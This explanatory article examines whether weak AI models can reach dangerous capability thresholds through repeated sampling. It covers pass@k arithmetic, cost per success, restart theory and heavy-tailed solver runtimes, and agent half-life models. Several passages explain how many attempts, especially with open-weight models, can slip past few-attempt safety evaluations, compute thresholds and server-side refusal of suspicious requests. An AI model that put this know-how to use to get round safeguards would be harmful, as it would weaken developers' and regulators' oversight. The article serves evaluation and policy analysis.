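# Whether repeated sampling lets weak AI models cross dangerous capability thresholds

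## Attempts, weak models and dangerous capability thresholds

Repeated sampling means running an AI model on the same task many times and keeping any run that succeeds. A model that nearly always fails may eventually succeed, provided that somebody can recognise the success and pay for the failed runs. This matters for safety because AI developers and governments now apply stricter safeguards when a model reaches some level of dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. If a less capable model can get the same results by trying thousands of times, it may make the same harm possible while staying below the threshold.

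An *attempt* is one independent run of a model on a task, with no memory of earlier runs. It can be short, such as writing a single function. A run in which the model works as an *agent*, taking many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser, also counts as one attempt, even if it lasts hours.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it uses those probabilities to pick one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same question should always get the same answer.

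A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which engineers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up numbers, which changes the rounding errors. When the engineers made the order of addition independent of the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

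A different token does little harm in a short biography, but in an agent's run every later step builds on the earlier ones, so a small difference can grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix. Runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to pursue different solutions. Temperature 0 didn't prevent this. On a single task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, although the testers reset the software to the same starting state each time.

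Repeated sampling depends on this variation. If every run came out the same, a second attempt would be worth nothing.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose a model has the same chance p of success on every attempt at a problem, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call *pass@k*, is therefore

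pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance of success on each attempt, p, is 0.1%, ten attempts give about a 1% chance of at least one success, a hundred give 9.5%, a thousand give 63% and three thousand give 95%. For small p, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p attempts, so each tenfold drop in p requires ten times as many. If p is one in a million, it takes about three million attempts, and if p is zero, no number is enough.

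By the same arithmetic, a short test can miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds on 0.1% of attempts will fail all ten attempts in a test 99% of the time, and the tester can't distinguish those results from the results of a model that never succeeds.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made the measure familiar. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. For three of the problems, the paper gives single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, a rate of 0.005 becomes a 39% chance of success over a hundred attempts, which illustrates how much repetition helps with a task a model can barely manage. The formula applies only to individual problems. Applied to the 28.8% average, it would predict that a hundred attempts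 solve practically every problem, but they solved only 70.2% because the problems differ so much in difficulty. For a set of problems, pass@k is the average of the single-problem values (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*).

The value of p has to be estimated from data, and putting a measured success rate straight into the formula tends to give too low an answer. Chen and colleagues instead generated n attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the s successes, and computed the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n would include at least one success: 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. They also found that the best settings depend on k. For one of the smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because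 with many attempts, variety matters more than a high average success rate. Someone planning a thousand attempts would therefore use somewhat different settings from an operator who tuned the model to do well in one.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that this reasoning assumes each attempt is an independent draw from the same model. The formula also assumes there is a *verifier*, something that can tell a successful attempt from a failed one. For Codex, the verifier was a set of unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. In mathematics it can be a proof checker, and in a search for security flaws it can be a program crash. Without a verifier, three thousand attempts might include three good answers with no way to pick them out. Verifiers also make mistakes, which matter more as successes get rarer.

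### Weak, frontier and open-weight models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. A *weak model* succeeds on a single attempt much less often than the best models of its time, and is usually smaller, cheaper or older. Both terms are relative, so a model's classification can change as newer models appear. In 2024, researchers used GPT-4o as one of the strong models to compare weaker ones against, but it is no longer a frontier model.

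An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. The term describes access rather than capability. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a set of 77 long computer tasks with a three-hour limit, the open-weight Kimi K3 came third of fifteen models, ahead of several that only their makers can run. It solved 17 tasks, while the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 37. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) found a similar split on office tasks, where the cheapest capable agent was a Chinese open-weight model and the most capable was a Western proprietary one. Access matters for repeated sampling regardless of the model's capability, because a company that serves a model over the internet can notice the thousandth suspicious request and refuse it, but nobody can do this for a model on a private machine.

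### What a success costs

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. Let E be the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the whole task still to do, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the average cost of a success to compare models. This cost is infinite when p is zero, however cheap the attempts are.

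Either model can have the lower cost per success. A strong model that charges $20 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $40 per success. A weak model at $0.10 an attempt costs $100 per success if p is 0.1%, and $10 if p is 1%. The two models break even when p is 0.25%. In general, the weak model is cheaper per success when the ratio of the strong model's success rate to its own is smaller than the ratio of their prices, which is 200 here. The comparison therefore depends on whether p is closer to 0.1% or 1%, and success rates that low are hard to measure. These costs are also averages, and at p = 0.1% one buyer in twenty will spend more than $300 before the first success. The cost per attempt, c, should also include the cost of checking the result, which can easily exceed ten cents if a person has to do it.

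Recent measurements are also mixed on whether weaker models cost less per success. On the long computer tasks, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $3.71 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $397. Hy4 solved only 15 of the 77 tasks, far fewer than Astra, but it cost $19 per solved task against Astra's $838. In *RoboQuest* (2026), where models steer a simulated robot through household puzzles, Claude Fable 5.1 was especially expensive per success because its attempts cost the most, and the far weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash was because it succeeded only 2% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-ranked model, cost the least per success, at roughly $16 ($997 for 500 attempts, of which about 61 succeeded), compared with about $169 for Fable 5.1.

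The hy4 comparison is limited because the $19 covers only tasks that hy4 could solve. In its one run at each task, hy4 failed at least 22 that GPT-6 Astra solved, and the benchmark doesn't show whether a hundred more runs would have helped. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows how retries tend to affect the cost per success. If p is the same for every task, giving up after a fixed number of failures leaves that cost at c/p, because average spending and the chance of success shrink in the same proportion. If tasks differ in difficulty, the easy ones drop out early and later attempts go to the hard ones. In records of one coding agent on 500 tasks, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per success from $0.70 to $1.32. The successes added by the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

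### Thresholds, and two ways of crossing one

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for hacking, High and Critical. A model counts as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development too. It applied the Critical rule in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model, and was pausing internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

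A *training compute threshold*, by contrast, is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, above which a model falls under a rule. A regulator can apply it before anyone has tested the model. But it covers only training, so it misses the computing power that repeated sampling uses later, when somebody runs the finished model.

"Crossing" a capability threshold can mean scoring above a line in a test or being able to cause the harm that the line represents. OpenAI's framework separates the two by describing its tests as a way to indicate when a model "may have" reached a threshold. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines the second meaning more precisely, as passing a "gate" beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The gate is higher for harms that require more resources or expertise, and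 actors who already have more money, skill and access are closer to passing it.

Extra attempts can lift a test score over the threshold without any change to the model, because the tester counts a task as solved if any of a hundred runs solves it. Whether they also bring the harm closer depends on how much the attacker can spend and what happens when an attempt fails. Three thousand attempts cost $300 at ten cents each, which almost anyone can afford, but $60,000 at $20 each. A failed attempt in a test wastes only the money spent on it, whereas one on a live network may alert its defenders. A model that passes the test may therefore be of little use to an attacker, while one that fails a test allowing few attempts may still be useful to an attacker who can make many more.

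### Three possible answers

On one view, repeated attempts can substitute for capability on a wide range of tasks. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a weak open-weight model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software issues. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time with one attempt. If dangerous tasks follow the same pattern, safety tests with few attempts and rules based only on training compute both understate the danger.

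A more cautious answer is that repeated attempts replace capability only if the chance of success per attempt, p, is not too small for the budget, failures use few resources and do no harm, and a verifier can pick out the success. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states that better judging can find a correct solution if one is among the attempts, but otherwise the model itself has to produce something different.

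The third answer is that a weak model soon reaches a *ceiling*, a success rate that no affordable number of attempts can exceed. *CurveShift* (2026) compared older and newer models on hard tasks. The older models solved 3.8% in a single attempt and 7.0% within ten, but they would have reached about 32% if the attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard. The newer models solved 27.6% in a single attempt. Most of the older models' failures were evidently not bad luck, though ten attempts is a small number. Brown and colleagues gave Pythia, a family of small models, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none. That result is still consistent with a success rate p of up to about 0.03% on any one problem, so where the ceiling lies depends partly on how much somebody is willing to spend.

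## Restart theory and heavy-tailed search times

The formula for the cost per success, c/p, treats an attempt's cost and success rate as fixed. In practice, whoever runs the attempts decides when to give up on each one, and a longer attempt costs more but is more likely to succeed. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to make that decision for programs that search for timetables, delivery plans and circuit designs. They found that repeatedly restarting a program that usually gets stuck can solve a problem quickly, but that in some cases restarting doesn't help or makes things worse.

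### When to give up on a run

Restart theory deals with *Las Vegas algorithms*, which are programs that make random choices and take an unpredictable time to finish, but are always right when they do. One example is a program that solves sudoku puzzles by guessing and undoes any guess that leads to a contradiction. Its finished grid is always correct, but a bad early guess can make it run a thousand times longer.

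Let T be the time a run would take if nobody interrupted it, with T infinite for a run that would never finish. The *runtime distribution*, F, gives the chance F(t) that a run finishes within time t. Now suppose somebody abandons every run at a *cutoff* t and starts a fresh one. Each run lasts for T or t, whichever is shorter, so its average length is E[min(T, t)]. It succeeds with probability F(t). With these two in place of c and p, the average total time A is

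A = E[min(T, t)] / F(t)

The numerator and denominator both depend on the cutoff t, and the best cutoff minimizes the ratio. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the numerator as the sum, over each step before t, of the probability that a run is still unfinished. That sum can't exceed t, so the average total time with restarts is finite whenever F(t) is above zero, even if uninterrupted runs have an infinite average.

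If F is known and the runs are independent, the best plan uses the same cutoff every time, because a failed run gives no information that would change the best cutoff for the next one.

*Faster Sampling-Based Motion Planning via Restarts* (Amato, Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) illustrates the formula with an extreme case, given here in minutes instead of seconds. A program finishes in exactly one minute with probability 1/100, and otherwise never finishes. With a cutoff of one minute, every run lasts a minute and the average total is 1/0.01 = 100 minutes. Without restarts the average is infinite, because 99 runs in 100 go on forever. Running 64 copies at once without restarts still leaves a slightly more than 50% chance that none of them ever finishes.

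In a milder case, a run takes one minute with probability 10% and 1,000 minutes otherwise. Without restarts, the average time is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 900 minutes. A one-minute cutoff reduces this to 1/0.1 = 10 minutes. The cutoff has to be roughly right, though. For any cutoff t between 1 and 1,000 minutes, the formula gives an average of 1 + 9t minutes. The average is 19 minutes with a two-minute cutoff, 901 with a 100-minute cutoff, which is no better than never restarting, and 4,501 with a 500-minute cutoff, which is five times as long. With a cutoff below one minute, no run ever finishes.

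With the one-minute cutoff, the average would still be 10 minutes even if each slow run took a million minutes to finish. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) expresses this with Q(q), the time by which a fraction q of all runs have finished. Up to a constant factor, the best achievable average is the smallest value of Q(q)/q. In the mild case, the fastest tenth of runs gives 1/0.1 = 10, while waiting for all of them gives 1,000. Restarts can therefore make a process fast even if its average run is slow, provided that a reasonable fraction of its runs finish early.

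### Falling, constant and rising hazard rates

Whether a restart helps depends on how a run's *hazard rate* changes as the run goes on. The hazard rate is the chance that a run finishes in the next moment, given that it hasn't finished yet.

Restarting helps if the hazard rate falls over time. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, compare a run that has already lasted t steps with a fresh one when r steps of budget remain. The old run can succeed at steps t + 1 to t + r, and the fresh run at steps 1 to r. With a falling hazard rate, each of the fresh run's chances is better than the old run's corresponding one. The hazard rate falls when early choices largely decide the outcome, because a run that is still going after a long time probably began badly.

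If the hazard rate is constant, restarting makes no difference, as long as the restart itself takes no time. Someone who tries random codes on a lock with 10,000 combinations, without tracking which have failed, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it on every try. They need 10,000 tries on average, whether or not they start over along the way.

If the hazard rate rises during an attempt, restarting makes the search take longer on average. Someone who never repeats a code opens the same lock after about 5,000 tries on average, since each failure leaves fewer codes to try. Starting over with all the codes in a new random order after every 5,000 tries raises the average to about 7,500, and starting over after every try raises it to 10,000. Restarting can also slow any task on which a run makes steady progress, because a new attempt loses whatever the last one learned or built.

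Real hazard rates can both rise and fall over time. In the mild case above, the hazard rate is 10% at the one-minute mark, zero for the next 998 minutes, and then 100%. Someone who has waited two minutes should restart, but someone who has waited 995 minutes should keep waiting, because only five minutes remain and a restart takes ten on average.

Jain and Vedam also prove that no fixed cutoff is best for every runtime distribution, and that an observer can't decide whether to restart from the absence of success alone. Their proof uses two kinds of program that look identical from outside. The first always finishes just after the observer has to decide, while the second finishes on its first step with probability p or never. Continuing is right for the first kind but useless for the second. Any rule that treats the two the same way, even a randomized one, must fall short of the best possible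 success rate by at least p/(1 + p) in one of the two cases, or a third when p is one half. Researchers therefore need to measure whether AI agents finish early or late, as restart tests on language models have begun to do.

### Restarting without knowing the runtime distribution

Usually nobody knows F in advance. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule in 1993 that works reasonably well for every F. Its run lengths, in whatever unit of time the user picks, are

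1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

You can generate the sequence of run lengths by counting up from 1 and listing, at each number, the powers of two that divide it. At 1 this gives a run of length 1, at 2 it gives runs of lengths 1 and 2, at 3 another run of length 1, and at 4 runs of lengths 1, 2 and 4.

The schedule spends equal time on each length. By the end of the first run of length 4, it has made four runs of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, spending four units of time on each length. By the end of the first run of length 1,024, it has spent 1,024 units on each of eleven lengths. If the best cutoff, rounded up to a power of two, is t, and a run of that length succeeds with probability p, then someone who knew t would need 1/p runs on average, taking a total time of about t/p. The schedule makes the same number of runs of length t but spends an equal amount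 of time on each of the other lengths. The number of lengths grows only as the logarithm of the total time, so if someone who knew t would take an average time W, the schedule takes at most a constant multiple of W log W.

For the program that finishes in one minute or never, not knowing the best cutoff adds only a modest delay. Every run in the schedule is allowed at least a minute, so each has the same 1 in 100 chance of finishing. The hundredth run ends after 280 minutes, compared with 100 minutes if every run is stopped after one minute.

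No schedule chosen without knowing F can do much better. This can be shown with a family of W programs, where the kth program finishes after exactly k minutes with probability k/W and otherwise never finishes. The first finishes after one minute with probability 1/W, and the last always takes W minutes. A user who knows F would need W minutes on average for any of them. To have a fair chance with all of them, a schedule needs around W/k runs of at least k minutes for every k from 1 to W. Its longest run must therefore last about W minutes, its second longest about W/2, its third longest about W/3, and so on. These lengths add up to W(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/W), which is roughly W times the natural logarithm of W. Amato and colleagues describe this geometrically, saying that a good schedule has to cover every combination of run length and success rate that amounts to the same total work.

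This guarantee applies to the average time of someone who can keep going indefinitely, and Jain and Vedam stress that it does not extend to a fixed budget. With a budget of 32 hours and a unit of one hour, the schedule makes 15 runs, the longest lasting eight hours. Every run would fail on a task that always takes nine hours, though a single uninterrupted run would finish it with 23 hours to spare.

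Practitioners often prefer less cautious restart schedules. In *Search in a Small World*, Walsh multiplied the cutoff by a constant factor after each failure, which reaches long runs sooner. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies how to choose one schedule for a set of problems whose runtime distributions may differ. Past experience with similar problems is valuable here because it removes some of the uncertainty about runtimes that causes the logarithmic overhead.

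### Heavy tails in real solvers

The theory would be of limited interest if real programs had roughly constant hazard rates. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000), Gomes, Selman and colleagues measured the runtimes of three solvers that were among the fastest of their day. Two of them, Satz and Relsat, handle satisfiability problems, in which many true-or-false variables must be set so that a long list of conditions all hold. The team built the third, for problems whose variables can take more than two values, with a programming library from the company Ilog.

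All three solvers *backtrack*: they set one variable at a time and, when they reach a contradiction, go back and change an earlier choice. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, picks which variable to set next. The solvers were originally deterministic, or nearly so, and the team randomized them by having them pick at random among variables that the heuristic ranked about equally. The search was still complete, so an uninterrupted run would eventually find a solution or prove that none existed.

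The test problems included school timetables, sports league schedules, deliveries by truck and aeroplane, the allocation of a processor's registers and the design of small adding circuits. Others were partly filled Latin squares, grids in which every symbol must appear once in each row and column. To separate luck from difficulty, the team ran a solver on the *same* problem up to 10,000 times with different random seeds. (Differences in difficulty across problems can produce similar curves, but for another reason.)

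On a Latin square of 11 rows with 30% of its cells filled in, half the runs finished after at most one backtrack, but one in 200 hadn't finished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% hadn't finished after a million. The average number of backtracks for the Latin square didn't stabilize with more runs, because an occasional enormous run kept raising it.

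A distribution with a *heavy tail* behaves this way. In the form that Gomes and colleagues used, the chance that a run needs more than x backtracks shrinks, for large x, like a power of x:

P(T > x) ≈ C·x^(−α)

The exponent α measures how quickly the long runs thin out, and C is a constant. The variance is infinite when α is below 2, and the average is also infinite when α is 1 or less. The team estimated α from the slowest 30% or so of runs, correcting for those they stopped at a limit, usually a million backtracks. All eight estimates were below 1, and the lowest was 0.102, for register allocation. The school timetable gave 0.219, four Latin squares gave between 0.153 and 0.466, and the delivery problem gave 0.360 with Satz and 0.670 with Relsat, which returns more cleverly to the choice that caused a contradiction.

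With α at 0.102, running ten times longer leaves 79% of the unfinished runs still unfinished. Even with α at 0.670, 21% remain unfinished. The average run times can't literally be infinite, since a complete search ends once it has tried everything. Gomes and colleagues accept this, and treat the power law as a good description over several orders of magnitude, up to limits that nobody reaches in practice.

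Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a 1/√(1 + t) chance of being unfinished at time t, which is a heavy tail with α = 0.5. Without a cutoff, the average search time is infinite. With a cutoff at time t, the cutoff formula gives an average total time of exactly 2√(1 + t), which is 4 for a cutoff of 3, 20 for a cutoff of 99 and 200 for a cutoff of 9,999.

Restarts remove the tail because the chance that a search is still unfinished after k runs, each cut off at time t, is (1 − F(t))^k, where F(t) is the chance that a single run finishes by t. This shrinks exponentially as k grows, which is faster than any power law. On a Latin square of 20 rows, about 70% of runs without restarts were unfinished after 300 backtracks. Restarting the solver every four backtracks reduced that share to about 0.01% after the same total number of backtracks.

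The team tried a range of cutoffs on the delivery problem. The third column below shows the cutoff divided by the success rate. This approximates the full formula by treating every run, even a successful one, as lasting until the cutoff.

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Cutoff ÷ success rate | Measured average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 133,000 | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,000 | 5,509 |
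| 16 | 0.9% | 1,800 | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,300 | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,900 | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 400,000 | 307,550 |

The shortcut comes close to the measured averages, except at the longest cutoff, where many successful runs finish well before the limit. A limit of 16 backtracks per run requires the fewest backtracks per solution, even though more than 99% of those runs fail. Runs of up to 128,000 backtracks succeed 35 times as often but use 165 times as many backtracks per solution. The success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to the computation needed per solution. An evaluator who gives every run plenty of time will report a much higher success rate, but also much more computation per solution. Runs limited to two backtracks found no solution in more than 300,000 total backtracks, so repetition is useless below some minimum run length.

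Restarts cut the time to solve the delivery problem from 108 minutes with the original Satz solver to 95 seconds. The time for one circuit problem fell from more than 24 hours to 165 seconds, and for a 16-team league schedule from more than 24 hours to 1.4 hours. Restarts helped with the league schedule as much by taking advantage of unusually short runs as by avoiding long ones. About 1% of its runs finished within 10,000 backtracks, while the estimated median was around two million.

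Not every search has heavy-tailed runtimes. Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail when they gave the delivery problem to Walksat, a solver that starts from a random guess and keeps making small changes. Runtimes of such solvers tend to follow an exponential distribution, which has a constant hazard rate, so restarts help much less. On a block-stacking problem, restarts cut the time only from 30 minutes to 23. The team never found heavy tails on problems without a solution, where a solver has to rule out every possibility and no lucky shortcut exists. Heavy tails have also lost favour as the explanation for why restarts help newer satisfiability solvers, which learn new conditions from their mistakes. Those solvers keep these conditions when they restart, so their runs aren't fresh attempts in the sense used here.

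Amato and colleagues tested restarts more recently in robot motion planning, applying several restart schedules to a standard planner that finds a path by growing a tree of random movements. Restarts made the planner three or more times faster in many cases where its runtimes varied widely, and in some they raised the share of tasks completed sixfold. In some tests, the restart schedules succeeded most of the time while the usual approach of running independent copies in parallel never did. Restarting did not help on a task where the planner's runtime was stable.

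### Backdoors: a few choices that decide the rest

*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) explains why the same solver can solve a problem very quickly on one run and very slowly on another. It defines a *backdoor* as a set of variables that, once set correctly, let a fast routine inside the solver finish the problem without further guessing. In the delivery problem, Satz needed to get only 12 of 6,783 variables right. A circuit problem had a backdoor of 53 variables out of 8,704, and two Latin squares had backdoors of 14 out of 1,235 and 15 out of 1,597.

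A run finishes almost immediately if it sets the backdoor variables first and correctly, but if it begins with a wrong choice, it may try exponentially many settings of the other variables before revising that choice. Williams and colleagues prove that the run-time distribution has a tail at least as heavy as a power law when the backdoor is small enough and the heuristic has a constant chance of picking a backdoor variable at each step.

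In their analysis, restarts keep the search time manageable if the backdoor is small enough. Suppose the backdoor has b variables with d values each, and at every step the heuristic picks a backdoor variable with probability 1/h. If the solver chooses values at random, a run without backtracking sets all b variables correctly with probability about (1/(hd))^b. When b grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem's size, this probability shrinks only as a power of the size, so restarting solves the problem in polynomial time. When b is a fixed fraction of all the variables, the search takes exponential time even with restarts.

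Whether repetition can replace ability depends heavily on the exponent b. With d = 2 and h = 2, the chance of getting each choice right is one in four, so five critical choices need about a thousand runs, twelve need 17 million and twenty need a trillion. A better heuristic that always picks a backdoor variable, but still guesses its value, raises the chance per choice to one in two and cuts the runs needed for twenty choices to a million. Repetition can therefore make up for poor judgement on a few decisive choices, but over a long series of them, a modest improvement in judgement helps far more than any realistic number of extra runs. The arithmetic is pessimistic because it allows no corrections. Satz solved the delivery problem, which has a 12-variable backdoor, in 0.9% of runs of 16 backtracks, so either its heuristic was much better than a coin toss or a little backtracking repaired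 many of its errors.

### Running several programs side by side

Someone who doesn't know which of two solvers will be faster on a given problem can run both and take the first answer. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) treats this as an investment problem. A user can spread computing time over several programs, as an investor spreads money over several assets, to get a better balance of return and risk. The "return" is a short average solving time, and the "risk" is how much that time varies.

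The patent that followed, Huberman and Lukose's *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, works this out for two programs that share one processor. If they get fractions f₁ and f₂ of its time and would need times t₁ and t₂ on their own, the pair finishes at t₁/f₁ or t₂/f₂, whichever is sooner. The user can calculate the average and spread of the finishing time for each split, and discard any split that another beats on both. Some splits beat either program alone on both measures. The two programs can be copies of the same one with different random seeds, which Huberman and Lukose tested with 10,000 runs of a graph-colouring program.

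Sharing a processor among copies of a program is a cruder method than restarting. For the program that takes one minute with probability 10% and 1,000 minutes otherwise, two copies at half speed take about 1,620 minutes on average. This is worse than running one copy, because both are usually slow and each takes twice as long. With 86 copies, at least one is almost certain to be fast, and the average falls to about 96 minutes. That is the lowest average for any number of copies, but it is still nearly ten times the 10 minutes that restarting takes. The advantage of sharing is that the user doesn't have to choose a cutoff.

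The best mix of search strategies also depends on the number of processors. *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (Gomes and Selman 2013, first published in 1997) compared two strategies on Latin squares of 20 rows. One, the erratic strategy, was more likely to finish within the first five backtracks, and the other was more reliable after that. With two processors, it was best to run the reliable strategy on both. With five, running the erratic strategy on two of them improved the average search time but slightly increased the variation. With twenty, running the erratic strategy on all of them was best on both measures, because at least one of the twenty copies was very likely to finish early.

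The same reasoning explains why Codex did best at a higher temperature when it had a hundred attempts instead of one. Ranking programs or models by their performance in a single run can also give the wrong order for someone who plans to run them many times. But if one program is ahead at every point of the runtime distribution, adding the other to the mix gains nothing. Gomes and Selman found that this was often true. On Latin squares with more cells already filled in, the reliable strategy was ahead throughout.

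### The assumptions behind restart theory

A Las Vegas algorithm stops only when it has a correct answer, but a language model often stops with a wrong one. Restart theory therefore applies to a model only when it is combined with a verifier. Jain and Vedam define T for an AI agent as the number of steps until an external check passes, with T infinite if it never does. The cutoff formula also assumes that starting a run and checking its result add no work. If each run has a fixed overhead s, the average total rises by s/F(t), which is largest for short runs. In the delivery problem, an overhead equal to 1,000 backtracks per run would raise the average total at a cutoff of 16 from 1,861 to about 113,000. The best cutoff in the table would then be 250, with an average total of about 69,000. Fewer, longer attempts can therefore take less work overall when a person has to inspect every result.

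The runs must also be independent, each with the same F. Fresh runs of one program on one unchanged problem meet this condition. They meet it even if the program tends to make the same mistake every time, because the shared mistake just lowers F(t) for every run. Independence fails when one run changes the conditions for the next. A solver can retry the same Latin square a million times without altering it, but an intruder who sets off an alarm on the first attempt faces a more watchful defender afterward, which lowers F for later attempts.

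Finally, every run needs a nonzero chance of finishing before the cutoff. Someone who doesn't know F can't rule out that F(t) is zero, so each failure does carry information. Suppose a program is equally likely to be one that succeeds in 1% of runs or one that never succeeds. After 300 failures, the chance that it is the kind that can succeed has dropped from 50% to about 5%, which weakens the case for a 301st run. A complete solver can prove that a problem has no solution if it runs long enough, but repeated sampling from a language model can't, however many attempts fail.

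## Do runs of an AI agent behave like a search worth restarting?

Restarting a solver helps when its chance of finishing in the next moment falls as the run goes on. An AI agent's run is harder to judge because the agent can make a mistake and keep going. A complete solver that hasn't finished may still find the solution, but an agent that misread a file an hour ago may spend the rest of its budget building on that mistake. Research on agents therefore mostly uses "hazard rate" for the chance that a run *fails* in the next moment, whereas restart theory uses it for the chance that a run finishes.

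### The half-life model

METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, collected the data behind most of this work. It timed people on 170 tasks in software, security and reasoning, and had AI agents try the same tasks. The longer a task took people, the less often the agents succeeded. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work that a person would need. If h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its success rate on a task of length t is

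S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's half-life, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Each added half-life of task length halves the success rate, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all go right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, completed half of the tasks that take a person 59 minutes.

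The average number of attempts per success is 1/S(t), or 2^(t/h). A model with a one-hour half-life therefore needs about 256 attempts at an eight-hour task, while one with an eight-hour half-life needs 2. The same models need 4 and 1.2 attempts respectively at a two-hour task, and 65,536 and 4 at a sixteen-hour task. If each attempt with the weaker model costs 200 times less, that model is cheaper overall only for tasks of up to about 8.7 hours. A long enough task cancels any fixed price advantage, because the number of extra attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task.

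The total work also depends on how soon somebody notices a failure. If all 256 attempts run to the end, they cover work that would take a person 2,048 hours. If each attempt is stopped as soon as it goes wrong, most attempts are short and the average total drops to about 370 hours.

### Whether the chance of failing is constant

With a constant hazard, the tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's data, found them to be four to six times shorter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard in favour of a slightly more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

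S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

The number of attempts needed is very sensitive to k. For the model that completes half of one-hour tasks, a k of 0.6 gives a 9% success rate on eight-hour tasks, or about 11 attempts per success instead of 256. A k of 1.5 would give more than six million attempts per success. Whether a weak model can get through a long task by repetition could therefore depend on k, which METR's success curves do not show.

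However, these curves average over tasks of differing difficulty, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. If a model had a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half, it would solve 45% of one-hour tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give 20% at two hours and 4% at four. The average curve therefore looks like a falling hazard, although the hazard is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds fitted to METR's data, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that *rises* during each task.

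Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, two runs of one task would agree only as often as expected by chance. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. If runs were independent given a task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

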